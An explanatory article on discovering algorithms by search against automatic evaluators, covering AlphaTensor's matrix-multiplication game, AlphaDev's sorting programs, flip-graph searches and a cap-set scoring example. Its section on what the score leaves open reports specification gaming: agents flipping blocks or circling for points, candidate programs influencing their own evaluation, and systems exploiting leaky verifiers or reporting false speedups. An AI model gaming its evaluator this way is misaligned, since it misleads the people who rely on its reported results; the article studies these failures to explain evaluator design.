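# Discovering algorithms and mathematics by search against automatic evaluators

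## How search against an automatic evaluator works

Search against an automatic evaluator is a method for finding algorithms and mathematical objects. A program or a trained model proposes many candidates. A second program, the evaluator, runs or inspects each candidate and scores it, and the high-scoring candidates guide later proposals. The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take decades to find a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than any known method, but a computer can check one almost instantly. Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, four of the best-known systems of this kind. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built another, the CUDA Engineer, which writes small programs for graphics processors.

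### The loop

The idea is older than any of these systems, and its simplest form is local search. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. The goal is a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. A program starts from a random graph and adds or removes an edge. It scores the new graph by counting the edges and subtracting a penalty for any triangle or four-cycle, and it keeps the change if the score rises. It repeats this until no single change helps. The program is then stuck, and its graph may be far from the best one.

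The newer systems keep this loop but replace the random changes with better-informed ones. In each round, the proposer produces a candidate, the evaluator scores it, and the system stores the candidate and its score. A selection rule then picks material from the store for the next proposal. *AgentDiscover* (2026), a paper on a recent system of this type, calls the store an archive and the selection rule a search algorithm. Nobody has to check anything between rounds, so the loop can run thousands or even millions of times.

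Before an AlphaEvolve search begins, people supply instructions for the task, an initial program, and the evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The evaluator has to rank failures as well as successes. If every candidate short of a full solution scores zero, the selection rule has no basis for choosing among them. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it did best where the score varied smoothly. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the ones that touch.

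### Two kinds of proposer

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev build each candidate step by step, treating each step as a move in a game. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor's neural network, which takes the current position and returns a probability distribution over next moves and an estimate of how well the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. It simulates many continuations, mostly through moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, and then plays the move that did best. When a game ends, its moves and result become training data for the network, so a good candidate influences later ones by changing the network's weights. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its own actions earn. AlphaDev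 works the same way, with processor instructions as the moves.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the CUDA Engineer instead use a large language model to write candidate programs. The system keeps a population of scored programs, copies some of the better ones into the model's prompt, and asks for a changed version. The evaluator then runs and scores the new program. A program that scores well joins the population and may appear in a later prompt. The language model doesn't need to be trained during the search, because improvements accumulate in the population.

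If the system always copied the single best program, the population would soon contain only near-duplicates of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* mentions two remedies. Island models evolve several populations separately, while MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best program in each group. It is unclear how much such refinements matter. *AgentDiscover* cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies, all with the same budget, in which none was reliably better than a simple one across models and problems. This gives some reason to look for causes other than the selection rule when one search succeeds and another fails, but it doesn't identify those causes.

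When the goal is a graph, a search among programs tests far fewer candidates than a search that edits graphs directly, because a call to a language model takes vastly more computation than adding an edge. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that it tests thousands or even millions of times fewer. They argue that the search can still be worthwhile because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones that trap local search often have none. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the best graph for the 50-vertex problem, has such a description. A search through short programs therefore favors the right sort of object from the start.

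### What the score leaves open

Whichever proposer a system uses, its score is outcome-only, meaning it depends on the result a candidate achieves, regardless of whether the candidate resembles a known method. Designers want such a score because a chess program given points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. If the program gets points only for winning, any way of winning counts, including ways that no player has thought of. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal.

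But because the evaluator doesn't check the method, a candidate can also score well without doing the task. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot instead flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face to the rewarded height without stacking the blocks. To rule this out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block sit squarely on the blue one. Such conditions are easy to leave out, and omitting just one is enough to allow this kind of failure.

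An exploit is a candidate that scores well through a defect in the evaluator rather than by doing the task. When an optimising system produces exploits, this is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and they attribute it to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that support this view. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and selected them for horizontal speed. Instead of walking, they grew tall and stiff and fell over, which moved them sideways very fast. Reinforcement learning, which optimises quite differently, later produced closely related tricks in another simulator. The strength of the optimiser still matters, because,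 as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. An evaluator that was safe with a weak proposer may therefore fail with a strong one.

Partial credit makes a score easier to improve but also easier to game, because a search can collect the credit without solving the problem. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, researchers rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

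Evaluators are even easier to exploit when the candidates are programs. Unlike a graph, a program runs on a computer, often the one that is scoring it, and Dharna and colleagues note that candidate programs can sometimes influence their own evaluation. Designers then have to rule out tampering as well as bad answers, and they seldom know the full list in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months running the system and studying its output to discover the hidden constraints that their problems needed.

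### Exact checks and sampled tests

Some defects come from a condition that nobody wrote down. Others come from a condition that the evaluator tests only in part.

An exact check is a test that a candidate can pass only if the claimed property holds. AlphaTensor's evaluator uses one to test algorithms for multiplying matrices. Each algorithm corresponds to a list of simple terms that must add up to a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. The evaluator subtracts the terms from the table one by one, and if only zeros remain, the algorithm is correct for all matrices of that size.

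A sampled test tries a candidate on only some inputs, so a wrong candidate can pass it. Most tests of ordinary software are sampled, because a program usually has far too many possible inputs to try them all. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which searches for sorting programs and scores their correctness by running each one on a set of test sequences and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. How much such a test proves depends on the inputs and on what the candidates can do. For example, if a program for sorting three numbers is tested only on the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, a program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. But if the candidates can only compare the numbers they receive and move them around, a test on every possible relative order, including ties,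 is an exact check.

Continuous mathematics has the same problem. An evaluator meant to check that a function is positive everywhere may test it only at a grid of points, and the function can be negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues call an evaluator with this kind of gap a "leaky verifier", and saw AlphaEvolve exploit such gaps.

### What a construction proves

Much of the mathematical work with these systems is a search for constructions, which are explicit objects whose existence proves a bound. In 1969 Volker Strassen gave a recipe for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, where the usual method takes 8. The recipe proves that 7 are enough, but not that 6 are too few, because that is a claim about every possible recipe. Likewise, the number of terms AlphaTensor finds is only an upper bound on the smallest number of multiplications needed. Fawzi and colleagues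 noted in 2022 that the best algorithm for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices was still unknown.

An evaluator that checks constructions can establish only one of the two bounds on an optimum. A construction gives an upper bound on the minimum when the aim is to make something small, such as a number of multiplications, and a lower bound on the maximum when the aim is to make something large. The opposite bound needs a proof, and a search's failure to improve on its best candidate is not a proof. Constructions do have the great practical advantage that anyone can check them without knowing or trusting the process that found them.

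### Nine points and a missing line

The cap set problem shows all of this on a small scale. It uses points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, added modulo 3, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 3. A cap set is a set of distinct points, no three of which sum to zero in every coordinate. Davis and Maclagan explain in *The Card Game SET* that three such coordinates sum to zero exactly when they are all the same or all different, and that three distinct points sum to zero exactly when they lie on a line. A cap set is therefore a set of points that contains no line. In SET, the 81 cards are the points in four dimensions, players race to spot lines, and a cap set is a layout without any lines.

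With two coordinates there are nine points, arranged like a tic-tac-toe board. *Partitions of AG(4,3) into Maximal Caps* (2013) counts 12 lines among them: three horizontal, three vertical and six diagonal, some of which wrap around from one edge to the opposite one. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because the four ways to choose three of them give the sums (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is (0,0).

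That construction proves that the maximum is at least 4. To prove that it is at most 4, Davis and Maclagan rule out every set of five points. Suppose five points formed a cap set. The grid splits into three horizontal lines, each containing at most two of the five points, so the lines must contain two, two and one. Call the lone point p. Four lines pass through p, and every other point lies on exactly one of them. The horizontal line through p contains none of the other four points, so they lie on the remaining three lines, and at least two of them must share a line. Those two points and p complete that line, which contradicts the assumption that the five points formed a cap set.

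An evaluator for the problem takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from itertools import combinations

GRID = {(x, y) for x in range(3) for y in range(3)}

def score(points):
    if any(p not in GRID for p in points): return 0    # points of the grid
    if len(set(points)) < len(points): return 0        # all distinct
    for a, b, c in combinations(points, 3):            # no three sum to zero
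        if (a[0]+b[0]+c[0]) % 3 == 0 and (a[1]+b[1]+c[1]) % 3 == 0: return 0
    return len(points)
```

Given the four points above, the evaluator returns 4. Without the line that checks for distinct points, it would return 8 for a list containing each of the four points twice. The loop goes through every choice of three entries from the eight. If the three entries are different points, their sum is not zero, as before. Otherwise they are some point a twice and another point b once. Modulo 3, a + a + b equals b − a, which is zero only if a = b, and the list has no third copy of a. The modified evaluator can't return a score higher than 8, because three copies of any point sum to zero and the different points in the list must still form a cap set.

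The test on triples was exact, but the evaluator no longer checked for repeated members. A mathematician might never state that condition, because a set has no repeated members by definition. The first check is just as easy to forget. If it is deleted instead, the list can include both (0,0) and (3,0), which Python treats as different pairs although they are the same point modulo 3, and the score is again 8. Alexander Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues of similar outputs in practice, including vectors that were all the same and triggered edge cases in the scoring code.

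On nine points, a score of 8 is plainly an error, because the proof rules it out. Research problems often have no proven upper limit on the score, or only a loose one. When Davis and Maclagan wrote, mathematicians knew only that the largest cap set in six dimensions had between 112 and 114 points (it has 112). Without the distinctness check, an evaluator would have given a list containing each point of a 112-point cap set twice a score of 224, which was obviously wrong. It would have given a list that repeated only one point a score of 113, which would have looked like a discovery.

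The evaluator that rewards cap sets and the one that rewards repetition differ by one line of code, and the search loop around them is identical. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the CUDA Engineer all ran some version of that loop. Which of their results were real may depend mainly on what their evaluators checked and failed to check, or it may depend just as much on the proposers, the problems and the people who examined the output afterwards.

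## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

The school method for multiplying two matrices A and B computes each entry of the product C from a row of A and a column of B. For 2 × 2 matrices, the top-left entry is c11 = a11b11 + a12b21. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight. Multiplying two n × n matrices this way takes n³ multiplications. Researchers count multiplications and largely ignore additions because the entries can themselves be large matrices, which take far more work to multiply than to add.

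### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's recipe computes seven products and then adds and subtracts them to get the entries of C. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, write the products as follows:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

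c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7        c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4                  c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
```

To check c11 by hand, expand the four products that go into it:

```
 m1 =  a11b11 + a11b22 + a22b11 + a22b22
 m4 =  a22b21 − a22b11
−m5 = −a11b22 − a12b22
 m7 =  a12b21 + a12b22 − a22b21 − a22b22
```

Five of the products, such as a11b22, appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave a11b11 + a12b21, the correct result.

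Every product in Strassen's recipe has its A entries on the left and its B entries on the right, and checking the recipe never requires swapping them. The recipe therefore still works when the entries are matrices, for which xy and yx usually differ. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the recipe to the blocks, and again inside each block product, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. This two-level method is called Strassen-squared. A method by Shmuel Winograd uses 48, but Fawzi and colleagues note that it requires xy = yx, which rules out using it on blocks.

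### Recipes as sums of tensors

The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication is a 4 × 4 × 4 table, with one position for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A position holds a 1 if the product of its A and B entries is a term in the sum for its C entry, and a 0 otherwise. For example, (a11, b11, c11) and (a12, b21, c11) both hold a 1. The table has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the school method.

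Each multiplication in a recipe corresponds to three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The list u gives the combination of A entries, v gives the combination of B entries, and w gives how much of the product goes into each entry of C. For m3, with the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists are u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying one number from each list, in every possible combination, gives the entries of a 4 × 4 × 4 table called a rank-one tensor.

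The table for m3 has four nonzero entries. Only the 1 at (a11, b12, c12) belongs in the answer. The other six terms must cancel the 1 at (a11, b12, c22) and the −1s at (a11, b22, c12) and (a11, b22, c22). A recipe is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to the multiplication tensor. The smallest number of terms that can do this is the tensor's rank, which is also the smallest number of multiplications any such recipe can use. For 2 × 2 matrices the rank is 7, because Winograd proved that 6 multiplications are not enough. For 3 × 3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer reported in 2022 that the rank was known to be between 19 and 23.

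### The rules of TensorGame

AlphaTensor searches for such sums by playing TensorGame, a single-player game that starts from the multiplication tensor. On each move the player chooses a triplet (u, v, w), and the game subtracts the corresponding rank-one tensor from the current table. The player tries to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible.

A good move can make the table look further from solved. Subtracting Strassen's m3 first removes one of the eight 1s but creates three new nonzero entries, leaving ten. A move from the school method removes one 1 and changes nothing else. A player who always chose the move that left the fewest nonzero entries could finish in eight moves and never find the seven-move solution.

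The player receives a reward of −1 for each move. Fawzi and colleagues set a limit of 125 moves, the number the school method needs for 5 × 5 matrices, which were the largest in the main experiments. If the table still has nonzero entries at that point, the player also receives a penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of what is left. The bound is computed by cutting the table into flat slices and adding their ranks, which are easy to find because each slice is an ordinary matrix. The penalty is therefore the number of further moves needed to clear the table one slice at a time.

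The penalty gives partial credit, since an unfinished game scores better when less work remains. In *Coast Runners*, partial credit let an agent score well without finishing the race. But in TensorGame, every correct algorithm outranks every incorrect one, because a finished game scores at least −125 and an unfinished one at most −126.

A table of zeros proves that an algorithm is correct for all inputs, because the terms then add up to the starting tensor, which fully defines matrix multiplication for that size. The proof doesn't rely on testing the algorithm on particular matrices. The entries are integers, so rounding can't make a small remainder look like zero. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with continuous optimisation, an older approach whose approximate decompositions often take considerable expert work to make exact.

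The form of the candidates prevents other exploits. A candidate is a list of numbers rather than a program, so it can't interfere with the code that scores it. Repeating a term, which exploited the cap-set evaluator when it had no distinctness check, uses another move and changes the sum.

### Learning to play

Choosing a move is difficult because there are so many options. For 4 × 4 matrices, u, v and w have 16 entries each. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor chooses each entry from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which gives 5⁴⁸ possible moves, more than 10³³. Chess and Go offer at most a few hundred moves per turn.

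No program can list all those moves, so AlphaTensor's network samples some of them and the tree search explores only those. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, adapted to take three-dimensional tables as input. It also predicts a range of likely final scores from each position, and the search uses the average of the top quarter of that range. This optimistic estimate makes sense because the game involves no chance and the researchers needed only the best game.

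At first the network had almost no good games to learn from. Because adding up random terms is easier than splitting a tensor into few terms, Fawzi and colleagues generated five million random lists of terms, added up each list, and trained the network to recover the terms from the sum. They called these examples synthetic demonstrations.

AlphaTensor also played the game in about 100,000 different bases. A change of basis rewrites the tensor in different coordinates without changing its rank, and any solution in the new basis converts back into an algorithm for the original problem. This gave AlphaTensor many versions of the same problem, and it had to do well on only one of them.

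Fawzi and colleagues tested how much these additions mattered by repeating the search for 4 × 4 algorithms in ordinary arithmetic with one component removed at a time. The full system reached 49 multiplications. Without changes of basis it reached only 58, and without synthetic demonstrations it reached 64, no better than the school method. All of these runs used the same game and exact check, so a sound evaluator was not enough to produce good results.

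Training on many sizes at once helped too. In arithmetic modulo 2, an agent trained on all sizes up to 5 × 5 found a 4 × 4 algorithm with 47 multiplications, while an agent trained only on 4 × 4 found none with fewer than 49. Training took a week and used 64 cores of Google's TPU chips to update the network and 1,600 processes to play games.

### Records in two kinds of arithmetic

The most striking result was the 47-multiplication algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Strassen-squared had held that record since 1969. AlphaTensor also reduced the count for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the previous best took 80 and the school method takes 100. Fawzi and colleagues combined its algorithms for small sizes to improve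 the records for more than 70 larger sizes, up to 12 × 12.

Saving two multiplications out of 49 sounds minor, but the saving compounds when the algorithm is applied to blocks within blocks. With k levels of blocks, it multiplies matrices of size N = 4ᵏ using 47ᵏ multiplications. Since k = log₄ N, the count is

47^(log₄ N) = N^(log₄ 47) ≈ N^2.777.

The exponent is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen's recipe and 3 for the school method. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, k is 6, and the new algorithm uses 47⁶ ≈ 10.8 billion multiplications, while Strassen's uses 49⁶ ≈ 13.8 billion. Theorists know methods with exponents below 2.38, but these save work only on astronomically large matrices.

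The other two algorithms are records only for their own sizes and don't lower the exponent. A 5 × 5 algorithm would have to use at most 91 multiplications to beat Strassen's exponent, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, and AlphaTensor's uses 96. The algorithm with 76 multiplications isn't for square matrices, but three versions of it, with the dimensions rotated, combine into an algorithm for 100 × 100 matrices that uses 76³ multiplications. Its exponent is about 2.821, slightly worse than Strassen's.

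The 47-multiplication algorithm has a different limitation. The game checked it exactly, but only modulo 2, and it doesn't work in other arithmetic. Modulo 2, adding and subtracting are the same and two copies of a term cancel, so an algorithm can rely on cancellations that don't happen with ordinary numbers. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert their algorithms to ordinary arithmetic by replacing some of the 1s with −1s, but a SAT solver, a program that settles logical yes-or-no problems, proved that no choice of signs would work.

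In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor never got below 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but it found many different algorithms with that count. Previously, the only known ones were Strassen-squared and its equivalents. Two algorithms are equivalent if a symmetry of the problem, such as a change of basis, turns one into the other. To tell the new ones apart, Fawzi and colleagues computed properties that no symmetry can change and counted the distinct values. Among more than 50,000 algorithms, at least 14,235 were non-equivalent, and none of these was equivalent to Strassen-squared.

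These algorithms all get the same score, but they aren't equally useful. Computers round numbers, and some of the algorithms magnify the rounding errors more than others. On one standard measure, where lower is better, Strassen-squared has a value of 144 and the new algorithms range from 136 to 1,046. The reward didn't include rounding error, so the search didn't favor algorithms that magnify it less.

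A skew-symmetric matrix is one in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found algorithms that use few multiplications to multiply skew-symmetric matrices of sizes 3 to 6 by a vector. The researchers noticed a pattern in these algorithms and proved that it works for every size n with (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as the best earlier method for large n. The general result needed a human proof because the game could only be used to check individual sizes.

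AlphaTensor could also use only the coefficients that its designers had listed in advance. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it miss efficient algorithms. Changes of basis loosen the restriction a little, since a solution found in one basis can have other coefficients when converted back, and some of the 49-multiplication algorithms contain −3 or −4. AlphaTensor's best algorithms for 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic used 49 multiplications, but *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) cites a later algorithm that uses 48.

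### Rewarding measured speed

Fewer multiplications don't always make a program faster, because chips also spend time on additions and moving data. In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed on two chips, an Nvidia V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2. The task was to multiply matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, each divided into 16 blocks. AlphaTensor looked for the best way to combine the blocks, and existing software carried out the block multiplications.

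A candidate had to be correct before anyone timed it. Only when a game ended with a table of zeros did the system turn the list of terms into code, compile it and send it to a machine with the target chip. Fawzi and colleagues give the resulting bonus as

5 × (time taken by Strassen-squared ÷ time taken by the candidate − 0.8).

A candidate that matched the speed of Strassen-squared earned a bonus of 1, and each further 0.2 in the ratio added as much reward as saving one multiplication. Only correct algorithms could earn the bonus, and it did not apply early in training, when the algorithms still used too many multiplications to be fast.

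Unlike the test for correctness, the timing was noisy. When the researchers used standard practice for timing Python code, their estimates of one algorithm's speed advantage over Strassen-squared ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the GPU adjusted its clock speed as it ran. Noise this large can mislead a search, because keeping the highest scores favors candidates that were timed at a lucky moment.

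They therefore timed the candidate and Strassen-squared one right after the other, when the clock speed was likely to be about the same, and recorded only the ratio. They did this four times and took the median. Each timing covered six multiplications in a row, each using the result of the one before. Without that dependence, the GPU might have run several at once and made the algorithm look faster than it was. The more promising a candidate looked, the more machines they tested it on, up to 17 for the top 5%.

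The researchers measured the winning algorithms again for the published figures. They fixed the GPU's clock at its maximum, compared each algorithm with the chip's standard multiplication routine, and took the median of 200 runs. They left out the time spent moving data onto the chip, splitting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result. They argued that users usually do many multiplications after loading the data once, and that a custom implementation could make the time for splitting and joining negligible. The figures therefore cover only the core computation, and a program that had to spend time on the omitted steps would gain less.

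The algorithm tuned for the V100 was 8.5% faster than the standard routine on that chip, according to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. The gain on the TPU was 10.3%. Strassen-squared was already about 4.2% faster than the standard routine on the V100 and 6.6% faster on the TPU, so AlphaTensor added about four percentage points on each chip.

DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), put the gain at 10–20%. This is higher than the V100 result at 8,192, the size used in training. However, the gains on the TPU rose with size. An algorithm tuned for matrices of size 16,384 beat the standard routine by 13.5% at that size.

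The faster algorithms used the same number of multiplications as Strassen-squared and more additions. By the usual measures they should have been no better, but the compiler could merge many of their steps into single efficient operations. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Timing the algorithms captured these effects without anyone describing the hardware. This was safe because an exact check came first and a list of coefficients can't alter the timing code. By contrast, Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, whose candidates were programs, reported many false speedups.

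### A cheaper search

Three days after the AlphaTensor paper appeared, Manuel Kauers and his graduate student Jakob Moosbauer, of Johannes Kepler University in Linz, reduced the record for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95. The title of their note, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is Still Not the End of the Story* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), includes the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors. They also found a 4 × 4 algorithm with 47 multiplications that is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's, and used no neural network for either result.

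Their method starts from a correct algorithm and keeps changing it in ways that preserve its correctness. The basic change, which they call a flip, applies to any two terms that share a factor. Writing ⊗ for the operation that builds a rank-one tensor from its three lists, a flip is

A ⊗ B ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ C′ = A ⊗ (B + B′) ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ (C′ − C).

On the right-hand side, expanding the first term gives an extra A ⊗ B′ ⊗ C, and the second term subtracts it again. The number of terms stays the same, but the new terms may match others in the recipe in ways that the old ones didn't. If two terms come to share two factors, they merge into one:

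A ⊗ B ⊗ C + A ⊗ B ⊗ C′ = A ⊗ B ⊗ (C + C′).

That saves a multiplication. The program makes random flips until it finds such a saving, then continues from the shorter algorithm. The correct algorithms and the flips connecting them form a network called a flip graph.

Every point on a flip graph is already a correct algorithm, so the search only needs to count terms. An unfinished AlphaTensor game, by contrast, may never lead to a correct algorithm. Kauers and Moosbauer report that their program could take 100 million steps on a flip graph within minutes, using almost no memory. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of random walks from the school method reached 23 multiplications, the record since 1976, within 10 million steps, but no walk reached 22.

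Their full paper, published that December, compares the results for all sizes up to 5 × 5. The cheaper search matched or beat AlphaTensor on every one. These are the sizes on which AlphaTensor or the flip-graph search had improved the record, with the remaining 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 results for comparison:

| Matrices | Arithmetic | School method | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs, 2022 |
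|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | ordinary | 64 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 80 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | 80 | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 125 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Kauers and Moosbauer searched modulo 2 and then tried to extend the algorithms they found to ordinary arithmetic. They looked for a version of each algorithm that also worked modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. This succeeded for the 5 × 5 algorithm with 97 multiplications. They also had more than 100,000 algorithms for the 4 × 4 case with 47 multiplications, and for all of these the method failed at the first step, modulo 4. This is further evidence that those algorithms depend on arithmetic modulo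 2.

The flip-graph search had help from AlphaTensor, so the comparison is not quite a defeat for AlphaTensor. Starting from the school method, Kauers and Moosbauer got no lower than 97 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2. They reached 95 only by starting from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication algorithm, which took seconds. For 4 × 4 matrices they started from the school method, but they told Quanta Magazine that they hadn't tried that size before because they believed nobody could beat Strassen-squared. Once they knew that 47 was possible, they found another example with a week of computing.

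The same method has since become much faster. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, ran a flip-graph search on a single Nvidia H200 GPU, starting from the school method. The search found a 4 × 4 algorithm with 47 multiplications in all ten runs, after 40 seconds on average. Forty-seven is still the record modulo 2, while flip-graph searches have lowered the 5 × 5 record to 93.

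AlphaTensor's neural network was not the only way to reach 47. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT who has held the record for the exponent, told Quanta that she found the result "a little overhyped" and saw AlphaTensor as one more tool. Kauers argued that finding small multiplication algorithms is a combinatorial problem of a kind already suited to computer search. In his view, the real test for machine learning would be to discover a qualitatively new algorithmic idea.

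## AlphaDev: shorter sorting programs

AlphaDev applied the same kind of search to programs. In June 2023 DeepMind published programs that AlphaDev had found for sorting three, four or five numbers. Sorting such short lists quickly matters because a library routine usually sorts a long list by splitting it into smaller pieces and sorting the smallest ones with programs written for exactly that length. The routine can call these programs thousands of times while sorting one long list.

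AlphaDev wrote in assembly language, whose instructions correspond to a processor's elementary steps. The short sorts need only three kinds of instruction. A move copies a value between memory and a register, one of the processor's few fast storage slots. A comparison records which of two values is larger. A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way. A program made of these instructions is branchless, meaning it runs the same steps in the same order every time. A program with branches jumps to different instructions depending on a comparison. The processor predicts which way each jump will go, and wrong predictions, which are common with random data, slow the program down.

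### The assembly game

The player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. After each move, the system runs the program on a fixed set of test inputs. The game state is the program so far and the resulting register and memory contents for each input. AlphaDev's neural network processes the instructions with a transformer and the register and memory contents with a second, simpler network. It guides a tree search, as AlphaTensor's network does.

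The reward has one part for correctness on the test inputs and one for speed, which either penalises each added instruction or uses a measured running time. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that one wrong instruction can ruin a whole program, which makes the game hard to explore. They made the game smaller by forbidding illegal and pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row.

### Testing every order

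Testing a short sorting program on every relative order of its inputs shows whether it is always correct, because its behavior depends only on which numbers are larger, smaller or equal. It treats 10, 50, 20 the same way as 1, 3, 2.

Three numbers have 13 relative orders: six with all the numbers different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal. Mankowitz and colleagues ran each candidate program on all 13. They needed 75 inputs for four numbers and 541 for five.

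Without ties in the test inputs, a wrong program could have passed. Suppose a program copies *a* into a spare register if *a* is less than *c*, and copies *c* into it if *c* is less than *a*. The register then holds the smaller number, unless the two are equal, in which case neither copy happens and the register keeps its old contents. Such a program can sort every arrangement of three different numbers and still turn 5, 7, 5 into 0, 5, 7, where the 0 is the register's old value.

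The number of orders grows quickly, reaching 545,835 for eight numbers. A well-known shortcut reduces the number of tests for sorting networks, which are fixed series of steps that each compare two positions and swap their values if they are out of order. If a network sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s, it sorts all sequences, so 256 tests are enough for eight numbers. The shortcut can fail in assembly, where the comparison and the moves that depend on it are separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every sequence of four 0s and 1s but not 4, 3, 2, 1.

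They proved that the shortcut is safe if the programs meet an extra condition. Whenever two compared values are equal, both registers in any conditional move that depends on the comparison must hold that value, so the move changes nothing. For sorting six to eight numbers, they searched only programs that meet this condition. This kept the check exact, but the search would miss any shorter programs that break it.

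### Length and measured time

For branchless programs, AlphaDev used length as a stand-in for running time. To check this, Mankowitz and colleagues timed correct programs of various lengths. The correlation between length and time was at least 0.98 for each input size from three to seven numbers.

A score based on length can't distinguish between programs of the same length, and their speeds can differ widely even when length and running time are highly correlated across programs of different lengths. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, listed 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three numbers and timed them all. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds and ranked 1,494th.

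AlphaDev also searched for variable sorts, which accept any list up to a maximum length and therefore need branches. The correlation between program length and running time was 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, about zero for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. For variable sorts, the researchers based the reward on measured running time.

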